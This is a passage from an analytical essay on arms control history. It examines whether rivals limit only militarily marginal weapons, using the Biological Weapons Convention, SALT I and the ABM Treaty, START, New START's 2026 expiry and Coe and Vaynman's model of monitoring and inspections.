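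The treaty therefore restrained Washington much less than its text suggests. The United States was going to give up the weapons anyway, and Kissinger remarked that other countries might not know this. He also thought the low priority of biological weapons was already "a form of tacit arms control", because attention from senior officials can raise a programme's priority. The treaty was shallow for the United States, but this has no bearing on whether rivals can sign deep treaties on central weapons, because biological weapons weren't central.

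### The two renunciations

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) put it into effect, committing the United States to give up all biological methods of warfare, lethal or not, and to do only defensive research. The Secretary of Defense was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Washington would also support the principles and objectives of the British draft, but not yet its specific provisions.

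The order still permitted research into the offensive aspects of biological agents that the United States needed to understand to defend itself. At the October meeting, Vannoy had said that testing defences required offensive weapons. Even the officials who favoured a purely defensive programme had struggled to distinguish defensive from offensive work, a difficulty that would persist under the convention.

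Nixon was much more cautious about chemical weapons. The United States renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals but kept its stocks to deter others and to retaliate. Nixon also promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, on the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

Nixon had not said whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. Toxins are poisons that living organisms make, but they do not multiply in the victim or spread between people. In use they therefore resemble chemical weapons, and officials disagreed about how to classify them. On 14 February 1970 he renounced toxins as well, whether produced by bacteria or by chemical synthesis.

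This second decision fits the low-value argument less well. Some military objections to germs, such as contagion, did not apply to toxins, and Nixon could have kept the option of making toxins synthetically. But a plant that grew bacteria for their toxins would have looked much like a germ weapons plant, so other governments might have doubted that the first renunciation was real. Credibility probably mattered more in this decision than it had in November. Still, the United States gave up only a small capability and kept its far larger stock of nerve gas.

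### Why Moscow accepted the split

The talks in Geneva made no progress for another year. The Soviet Union and its allies still wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, as did many non-aligned states, which feared that a biological ban would take away the pressure for a chemical one. The United States and Britain would not accept a chemical ban without verification. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union changed its position and proposed a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins.

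The Soviet leaders' reasons are less well documented than the American ones. The deadlock must have been one, since by then a biological treaty was the only one on offer. The timing suggests that they also wanted a diplomatic success. On the same day, the Communist Party opened its 24th Congress, where Leonid Brezhnev set out a "peace programme" that called for bans on weapons of mass destruction. The treaty also required little of them on paper. It provided for no foreign inspectors and let them keep a chemical arsenal that most American analysts thought was several times larger than their own country's. The United States had already destroyed some of its biological weapons, or was preparing to, so Moscow would not have to match any new American concession.

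On this evidence, Soviet leaders could have accepted the split because they thought biological weapons were of marginal value, as Washington did, or because they valued the weapons and expected to keep them secretly. The diplomacy would have looked the same either way, so we can infer little from the signature alone about how much they valued the weapons.

The American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 5 August 1971. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, after the US Senate approved both it and the Geneva Protocol.

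### What the convention bans and what it lacks

Under Article I, members may never develop, make, store or otherwise obtain a biological agent or toxin unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it, justifies both the kind and the amount. The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Members had nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy any banned items they held or divert them to peaceful use, and they may not help anyone else acquire them.

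The test for biological agents is therefore purpose. The treaty has no list of forbidden microbes and no limit on quantities. A laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. This lets the ban cover diseases that were unknown in 1972 without restricting medical work. However, an inspector who found the pathogen would still have to work out what it was for to establish a violation.

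Unlike the British draft of 1969, the convention does not expressly ban the use of biological weapons. It leaves that to the Geneva Protocol, although a state could hardly use these weapons without breaking the convention's ban on possessing them. The convention does not ban defensive research either. To satisfy those who had wanted a single treaty on biological and chemical weapons, members promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and about twenty years later they concluded a ban with inspections.

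The convention has no inspectors or inspection agency. Members agree to consult one another about problems, and a member that suspects a violation may complain to the UN Security Council. If the Council decides to investigate, all members must cooperate. But the three governments that looked after the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, each had a veto in the Council and could therefore block an investigation of themselves or their allies. Russia lodged the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine, and the Council voted down its proposal for an inquiry.

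Baruch had refused to let permanent members veto the punishment of atomic violations. In 1972 the United States accepted a veto even over an investigation. One would expect this contrast if Washington thought a hidden Soviet bomb far more dangerous than a hidden Soviet germ weapon. That judgement may have been wrong, and the Soviet Union went on to violate the convention on a very large scale, but the low-value argument depends on what governments believed when they signed.

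### Did Washington really think the weapons useless?

Some historians doubt that Nixon's government believed its own explanation. Nixon had called biological weapons "unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable", and warned of global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on biological and chemical weapons, calls these reasons demonstrably false in *Biological warfare* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme. Large field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and trials in the 1960s suggested that an attack could threaten an entire city's population. None of the agents in the American arsenal was contagious, so they could not have started a global epidemic.

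Tucker finds it more plausible that Washington worried about poorer countries. Biological weapons were cheap, and a hostile government might have used them to offset American nuclear weapons. On this account, Nixon renounced them partly to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons had little military use and were not worth the effort.

The secret papers of 1969 support part of this. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that a state with even a limited modern industrial base could acquire a crude chemical or biological capability without great expense. When Kissinger asked whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone at the meeting agreed that they could. Nobody disputed Vannoy's view that the weapons could kill large numbers of civilians, and the staff summary acknowledged that a clandestine attack could kill large parts of the American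 population.

But officials told one another much the same in private, which counts against the claim that Nixon hid his government's real view of biological weapons' military value. The top secret staff summary also described the weapons as relatively unreliable and uncontrollable. Neither the summary nor Kissinger's talking points contains a proposal to mislead anyone. The staff who wrote the summary could have been sincere but wrong. They may have known little about the field trials, and the summary may have been slanted, since the Joint Chiefs complained about the balance of the report on which it was based.

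Distinguishing two senses of military value also resolves much of the dispute. The field trials bear on what a biological attack could do. Kissinger's staff were mostly asking what biological weapons added for a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads, which could do more damage, faster and more reliably. Biological weapons could be worth a great deal to a government without nuclear weapons, so Washington could consider them marginal for itself and still fear their spread.

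The BWC is a less clear case for the low-value argument because Washington supported it partly to discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons. That would reduce the danger to the United States however much it valued its own stocks. Issues in Science and Technology records the disagreement over whether this worked. Regis calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others continued their programs. Tucker thinks that is too harsh, and argues that many more states would probably have pursued the weapons if the United States had not discredited them by giving up its own. His argument seems reasonable, though there is no way to know how many would have done so.

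Tucker suggests that Nixon may also have renounced biological weapons to deflect widespread criticism of the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The decision fits this explanation well, because Nixon exempted tear gas and herbicides from his renunciations and gave up only weapons that American forces were not using. The armed forces bought four million pounds of one type of tear gas in the 1969 budget year, mainly for Vietnam.

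Protest at home probably explains the timing of Nixon's decision better than his choice of which weapons to give up. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah killed some 3,000 sheep, by Tucker's account. Further controversy followed over the transport and overseas storage of chemical weapons, and Congress was considering restrictions when Laird asked for his review. Yet most of these incidents concerned chemical weapons, and if public anger had been decisive, Nixon would probably have given those up first. Instead he kept them and gave up biological weapons, which had caused less controversy but which his advisers thought less useful.

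*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) re-examines the Nixon administration's decisions on germs and toxins, including some of their unintended consequences. The motives that Tucker and Regis discuss are compatible with one another and with a sincere belief that the weapons had little military value. A government that wants to please its critics or set an example to poorer states will look for something it can do without. Low military value explains why Nixon could give up biological weapons, and the other motives help explain why he did so publicly rather than just letting the programme run down.

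American officials had much less evidence when they extended this judgement to other countries. The staff summary stated that no nation was known to consider biological warfare vital, or even important, to its security, but officials had very little information about the Soviet Union. The CIA's representative told Kissinger that the agency had no information on Soviet plans, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group described useful intelligence on Soviet production, weapons and stocks as "nonexistent".

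## The case that shared danger brought limits on central weapons

Six weeks after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow limiting long-range nuclear missiles and the defences against them. Both governments considered their nuclear missiles important. The first rival to the low-value argument is that they agreed to these limits because the weapons endangered both countries, however much each valued its own.

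*Strategy and Arms Control* (Schelling and Halperin, 1961) gives the classic version of this explanation, starting from the interest that enemies share in avoiding a nuclear war. Schelling (2005) wrote in an essay first published in 1960, "We can both suffer losses, and this fact provides scope for cooperation."

Their main worry was surprise attack. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, a government that expects war has a reason to strike first, even if it would prefer peace. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to strike even sooner. The remedy is to ensure that neither side can escape retaliation, which may mean giving up some weapons and building more of others. An accurate missile in an exposed silo gives the other side a reason to attack first. A submarine that can hide at sea and destroy cities makes a surprise attack pointless, because the attacker's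 own population remains exposed to retaliation.

If this is right, a weapon's power can make agreement more likely. Under the formula for the Baruch Plan, a government can tolerate more risk of cheating when a mutual limit is worth more to it, and a limit on the most dangerous weapons may be worth a great deal.

### How a missile defence can make both sides less safe

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90% of the other's force. The victim would fire back its remaining 100 missiles, which is enough to deter the attack.

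Now one country builds a defence that can stop 90 warheads. It is nearly useless against a surprise attack, since 910 warheads would still get through. But if that country strikes first, its rival can retaliate with only 100 warheads, and the defence stops all but ten. The rival can see that the defence might protect an attacker from most of the retaliation, and in a crisis it would be tempted to fire before it lost the ability to retaliate.

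In general, if a country has N missiles, loses a share k of them to a first strike, and faces a defence that stops D warheads:

retaliating warheads that arrive = N × (1 − k) − D

The rival can restore its deterrent by building more missiles. To land 100 warheads against 90 interceptors, it now needs 190 missiles to survive a first strike. If it still expects to lose 90% of its force in that strike, it needs 1,900 missiles, 900 more than before the interceptors were built. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the danger for a country with many submarines at sea, which are hard to find.

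President Johnson made the argument about cost in a secret January 1967 letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, which Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences and more weapons that could get through Soviet ones. If he did, Moscow would feel compelled to follow, and both would pay "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". Kosygin was not persuaded at first, and when the two men met at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, he defended missile defences on the ground that they save lives.

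### The two agreements of May 1972

Under the ABM Treaty, both governments agreed to leave nearly all of their people undefended against missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States completed a site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months.

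The five-year SALT I Interim Agreement covered offensive missiles. It froze land-based launchers at the number each side already had or was building, 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet launchers on submarines, but each side had to retire older launchers one for one to reach those figures. With those retirements, the overall maximum was 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the lower figure partly because it was ahead in bombers and in the number of warheads per missile, which the agreement did not limit.

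### Was missile defence worth having?

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, called himself an arms controller in the 1970s and early 1980s, but his account of the ABM Treaty supports the view that low military value made agreement possible. In *Whatever Happened to Arms Control?*, Freedman (2025) writes that both governments had recognised how easily an attacker could overwhelm missile defences with decoys and multiple warheads, so signing away "expensive and useless systems" was "an easy win". He also points out that mutual vulnerability was already largely in place by the mid-1960s, which makes it unclear what the treaty was supposed to add.

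Some senior American officials thought missile defences had military value. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard expected American electronics and computing to produce a much better defence than the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites. Its first phase survived in the Senate that August only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than two sites, and began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also wanted a strict limit, but because they thought missile defences would upset the balance whichever side had them.

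Maurer uses the episode to show that a single treaty can serve three purposes: stability, by limiting weapons that reward a first strike; advantage, by holding a rival back more than oneself; and disarmament, by shrinking arsenals and weakening the interests that promote them. Officials who wanted stability got an immediate limit. Those who wanted advantage got a withdrawal clause and the right to keep testing, though allowing tests made Soviet cheating harder to detect. They hoped to improve the technology until Congress was ready to pay for it. By the 1980s, supporters of nuclear disarmament had also come to support the treaty, because they thought deep cuts in missiles were possible only if both sides stayed vulnerable.

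Shared danger was only part of the American motive. Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

But Maurer's history is also evidence against calling the treaty an easy win. In the summer of 1970 it seemed that Congress might fund more sites after all, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer Washington had made. They pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for thousands of short-range interceptors beside the missile silos. Nixon and Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equality, so Nixon gave up an option that his defence secretary badly wanted.

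Missile defence was still marginal in 1972, in that no American war plan relied on it. Nixon gave up a capability the United States might have had later. Its value was uncertain, and the next generation of officials disagreed about it as much as Laird and Rogers, the secretary of state, had. In 2002 the United States left the treaty to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, although Perkovich notes that Russia was complying at the time.

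### A freeze on launchers, with warheads left free

The Interim Agreement is a better test because long-range missiles were central to both sides' war plans. The strictest reading of the low-value argument holds that rivals sign treaties only about marginal weapons, and this agreement is enough to refute it. SALT I is much more consistent with the second reading, that treaties on central weapons are always shallow.

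The ceilings were close to what each side had or was already building. Maurer mentions critics who say that arms control merely ratifies the existing balance, and a freeze is a clear example. SALT I did lead Moscow to retire about 200 older land-based launchers to stay within the limit as new submarines entered service during the 1970s, but Moscow was exchanging old missiles for better ones. Freedman writes that negotiators had no theory of how many missiles were enough. They settled for rough parity, and the talks became "a grand accounting exercise" in which differences of no military importance could hold up a deal.

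Multiple warheads were a much bigger gap in the agreement. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a different target. By the late 1970s it had put three on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. The agreement allowed all of these, some 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The Soviet Union followed a few years later.

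Multiple warheads on land-based missiles should have been a high priority for limits by Schelling and Halperin's reasoning, because they increased the temptation to strike first. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, then with one warhead per missile it uses two missiles to destroy one and finishes the exchange worse off. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy five missiles for each one it fires.

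In 1970, both governments proposed bans on multiple-warhead missiles, each on terms the other was almost certain to refuse. The United States, which was well ahead in testing, wanted to end flight tests and send inspectors to Soviet missile sites. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but remain free to test. It looks very much as if both governments were protecting a weapon they valued. The difficulty of monitoring a ban is another possible explanation, because the satellites that made the launcher freeze possible could not show how many warheads were inside a missile.

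SALT I did not obviously save money either. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington, who complained in early 1972 that the administration was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Perkovich explains that presidents usually need military leaders to endorse an agreement, and in return they often have to support new weapons that the agreement does not restrict.

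### Keeping the bomb from other countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also dealt with the most powerful weapons of the age, and the superpowers worked together on it, presenting identical drafts in August 1967. It recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone else or help other states make them. All other members promise not to acquire them and to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

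The bomb's military value helped bring about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every new nuclear state would have been harder for the superpowers to coerce and might have dragged one of them into a war. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. Washington gave up a faltering plan for a NATO nuclear fleet whose mixed crews would have included West Germans.

However, neither superpower gave up any weapon of its own. They cooperated to keep a valuable weapon scarce. The countries that gave up an option were those without the bomb, including some, such as Sweden, that had seriously considered building one. The treaty shows that rivals can work together on a technology central to their power, but it is weak evidence of whether they will limit their own use of it. Shared danger and a shared interest in staying ahead of other countries both explain the treaty well.

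### The hotline, accidents and incidents at sea

The superpowers also tried to make their most important forces less dangerous without reducing them. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. Johnson and Kosygin used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Johnson explained why American carrier aircraft had taken off in the eastern Mediterranean.

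The accidents agreement of September 1971 went further. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. Each also promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if these could create a risk of war. Each would give notice of missile tests that went beyond its own territory towards the other.

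The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 addressed years of harassment between the ships and aircraft of the American and Soviet navies. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement prohibits mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and requires captains to signal their intentions when they manoeuvre nearby. The two navies meet every year to review incidents. By most accounts, dangerous encounters became less common after the agreement.

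These agreements are good evidence that enemies saw a common danger and acted on it. But they are consistent with the low-value argument, because neither side gave up any weapons. Even at sea, the US Navy rejected a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances between ships, which would have hampered its surveillance, and the agreed rules barely apply to submerged submarines.

The superpowers' risk-reduction measures have lasted well, perhaps because neither side had to give up much. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes the round-the-clock nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow added later. On 11 September 2001, American officials used their centre to assure the Kremlin that heightened US defences were not aimed at Russia.

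### The ceilings of 1990 and 1991

The objection that ceilings only matched existing forces is much weaker for the last agreements of the Cold War. The table compares these agreements with SALT I and New START, the 2010 treaty that was the last to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | Limits on each side | Forces beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet missile launchers | About the same |
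| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (1990) | 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft, 2,000 attack helicopters | About 59,000 Warsaw Pact tanks, by its own count in 1989 |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | About 10,600 American and 10,300 Soviet warheads, by the treaty's counting rules |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, 800 launchers in all | 1,800 American and 1,537 Russian deployed warheads in February 2011 |

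The conventional forces treaty set limits for each alliance as a whole, between the Atlantic and the Urals. It was aimed mainly at the Soviet capacity for a rapid armoured attack on Western Europe, which had been central to both alliances' planning for decades. Members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. Before signing, Moscow also moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other vehicles east of the Urals, which kept them outside the limits but far from the front.

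START I cut counted warheads by about two-fifths. It also halved the Soviet force of 308 heavy missiles, each carrying ten warheads, which American planners feared could destroy US missile silos in a surprise attack. Schelling and Halperin's theory would especially apply to such missiles, and Moscow valued them highly. START I is therefore better evidence for the shared-danger argument than anything signed in 1972.

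One can still object that 6,000 warheads were more than enough to destroy the other side, so the few thousand given up had added little. Bomber weapons were also undercounted, since a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. A more serious objection is that both treaties came as the Cold War was ending. Gorbachev had announced large unilateral cuts in conventional forces in December 1988, the Warsaw Pact was falling apart by the time its members signed, and the Soviet Union dissolved five months after START I. We don't know how many of these weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaties, and the thaw in relations may account for much of the reduction.

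### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had been losing force since 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and stopped allowing inspections while saying that it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for another year without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty ended without a formal American reply.

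Trump said he wanted a better treaty. His undersecretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, complained that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and called Russia's greater number of them an "intolerable disadvantage". He said that a future agreement must also deal with China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and said that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did. That may have preserved some restraint, but it binds neither side. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the two countries as having no treaties, tacit understandings or negotiations on limiting nuclear arms for the first time since the 1970s. The 1971 accidents agreement remains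 in force.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated the line, first used by Reagan and Gorbachev, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. But Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

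That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks whether he will give up 2,000. He said that "you only need about ten", but that cutting deeply was "a hard thing" for him. If he meant it, a government can consider most of its arsenal militarily unnecessary and still find it very hard to give up.

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China start by agreeing to notify one another of missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two. More ambitiously, all three could observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has, so Beijing might accept the limit because it would give up very little.

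Even a dialogue on risks may be slow to begin. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin, with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). On 26 November, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported that Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov had said the three governments had not yet planned any separate consultations on nuclear risks, though their diplomats were free to arrange them.

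## The case that monitoring, not military value, decides

A government may fear nuclear war as much as its rival does and still refuse to limit its weapons, because it cannot tell whether the rival would keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman use this problem to explain arms control, arguing that rivals limit the weapons they can safely monitor and compete in the rest. A weapon's military value matters mainly in relation to how well each side can detect cheating.

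### A bargain not to arm

Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals who can foresee where an arms race will leave them don't settle for that outcome now and save the money. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete unless something stops governments from allowing inspections, since a government that isn't arming could prove it by letting its rival inspect.

In their model, two states have a dispute, say over territory. One, the builder, can try to make a new weapon, while the other, the watcher, looks for signs of it. In each period the watcher either offers terms or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the builder accepts the terms, it then decides whether to spend money on the weapon. The attempt may fail, but if it succeeds, the builder can demand better terms.

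In an arms control deal, the builder does not arm, and in return the watcher offers it better terms than it would otherwise get. The watcher withdraws those terms if it catches the builder cheating. The two sides don't need to trust each other, as long as the builder expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain.

### The condition for a deal without inspections

Suppose the watcher relies entirely on its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if, and only if:

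δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is how much the builder values a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- λ is the chance that one period's spending produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the deal is worth to both sides together compared with having no deal.
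- k is what the attempt costs the builder in one period.
- W is what the builder can expect from then on if it gets the weapon.
- V is what the builder can expect from then on if the watcher catches it and the deal collapses.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which depends on military value through W − V. The left side is the builder's expected punishment. The watcher can take away at most S. It does so if it detects a failed attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes everyone learns of a finished weapon at once.

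The following example uses invented numbers (δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and S = 5) to compare a marginal weapon with a valuable one.

| | Marginal weapon (W − V = 4), temptation 0.18 | Valuable weapon (W − V = 15), temptation about 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring (τ = 0.1), punishment about 0.90 | Deal possible | No deal |
| Better monitoring (τ = 0.5), punishment about 2.61 | Deal possible | Deal possible |

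If both governments had poor monitoring, they would agree to limit only marginal weapons, and a historian might conclude that low military value was a precondition. With better monitoring, the same governments could limit the valuable weapon too. A chance of about 18% per period of catching an attempt to cheat would be enough.

The example simplifies by holding S fixed. In their proofs, Coe and Vaynman let each side's expectations without a deal depend on how good the weapon is, so a change in W can also change V and S. If the watcher would tolerate the weapon, a deal saves only the cost of making it, and S is small. If the weapon would provoke a war or an arms race, a deal saves much more. Raising S from 5 to 7 would make a deal on the valuable weapon possible even with poor monitoring. The shared-danger argument is therefore consistent with this model, since a more dangerous rivalry can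 make a deal worth more.

The condition also helps explain why the superpowers capped their nuclear missiles instead of banning them. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none. This partly supports the low-value argument, because under a high ceiling each side risks only what a few extra weapons would add.

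### What else the inspectors see

Where spies and satellites are not good enough, the builder can let inspectors in. But inspectors at a military base may learn how to attack it, or find out about weapons the deal does not cover. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the builder can safely allow, no deal is possible.

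In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the builder was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however valuable the weapon. This result is the model's most direct challenge to the low-value argument. A watcher with perfect monitoring would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would leave it no weaker, and both sides would avoid the cost of arming.

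Real inspections do reveal other things, and military value then matters in two ways. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the weapon is more valuable. The builder of a more valuable weapon also needs better terms to stay in the deal, because it could expel the inspectors and arm openly. Those terms leave less for the watcher, who is then more tempted to use what the inspectors have seen. Coe and Vaynman's own conditions therefore imply that a valuable weapon is harder to limit unless inspections are harmless.

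How much inspections reveal depends on the weapon and the country. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and often civilian, so inspecting them exposes little else. But a state could turn the nuclear material into a bomb at any of many military bases and pass the work off as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to visit those bases to check. A secretive state also has more to lose from any visit than one whose press already reports on its army and economy.

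Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors who visited that office or searched his palaces might have learned how to reach him. Iraq had no such weapons left to hide, so their military value cannot fully explain the obstruction, although Iraq did plan to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

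American officials recognised the trade-off as early as 1951, when a CIA estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman noted that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but disclose more American secrets. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the UN that, until disarmament was complete, a state might use information from inspections against the security of the country it inspected. Coe and Vaynman use the same trade-off to explain the INF Treaty of 1987, which they say became possible once negotiators had designed inspections that exposed few other secrets.

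### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

The naval treaties between the world wars are a useful test because the same governments were discussing ships, aircraft and armies in the same years. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the number and size of their battleships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. The great powers agreed to limit battleships even though these were central to naval war plans, but they reached no agreement on aircraft or land forces.

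Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily governments could monitor each weapon. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns, because spies and other sources would soon report a new ship. A navy might exceed its tonnage limit without anyone noticing, but only slightly.

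Aircraft were harder to monitor because civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production, and an air force could convert airliners into bombers. Armies posed a similar problem where conscription had trained a large reserve. France wanted inspections for any deal on air or land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

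This comparison weakens Gray's use of the naval treaties as evidence that arms control merely follows political relations. Relations between London and Paris were the same whether their diplomats were discussing ships or aircraft, so relations alone cannot explain why only the talks on ships succeeded.

Military value is harder to rule out. In the 1920s nobody knew how useful aircraft would be in the next war, and that uncertainty alone may have deterred governments from agreeing to a limit. Coe and Vaynman considered another explanation, that states wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, but found little support for it in the conference records or in British and American internal discussions.

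They also claim that inspections could have solved the problem on land and in the air, since the Allies had monitored Germany closely after the First World War. But inspectors there struggled to tell military machinery from civilian, according to Richard Shuster's history of the inspections, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) draws on. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. If close inspection can miss this much, perfect monitoring may be impossible for some technologies, however much a government is willing to reveal.

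Good monitoring did not keep the naval treaties in force either. Japan abandoned them in the mid-1930s after its politics changed, and the other signatories could not prevent the new ships they saw coming.

### The missile freeze of 1964

In January 1964, President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The talks failed, but eight years later the two governments froze their missile launchers in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the later freeze possible.

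The American freeze plan relied on inspectors. As Vaynman and Volpe describe it, each side would have had to declare its factories for missiles and space rockets, because the two products were similar enough that a government might stockpile one and convert it into the other. Each side would also have had to announce every launch and let observers see the rocket beforehand. Moscow rejected the inspections. American officials also had doubts, because inspecting re-entry vehicles, the parts of missiles that carry the warheads, might reveal warhead designs or the devices that helped warheads get past defences.

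By the time of SALT I, Washington had dropped its demand for inspections and was willing to rely on satellites. The earlier plan covered missiles, but satellites could count silos and submarines more reliably, so SALT I limited launchers instead.

American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so their arrival is only part of the explanation. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main sites of the Soviet space programme but still had trouble telling its rockets from military ones. Vaynman and Volpe think a change in the rockets was important too. During the 1960s both sides began to put their missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and still took off from well-known launch pads, which made the two much easier to tell apart from above. On either account, monitoring improved between the two negotiations.

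The number of missiles on each side had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved its lead, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. Moscow would therefore have had a strong reason to refuse the freeze even if inspections had revealed no secrets. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in launchers. Because monitoring improved in the same years that the Soviet Union caught up, comparing the two negotiations cannot show which change mattered more.

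The decision to limit launchers is better evidence that monitoring was decisive. Although the missiles were what mattered, the two sides limited launchers because satellites could count them. Parity might explain why Moscow was ready for a freeze, but not why the freeze applied to launchers instead of missiles.

### Three inspections or seven

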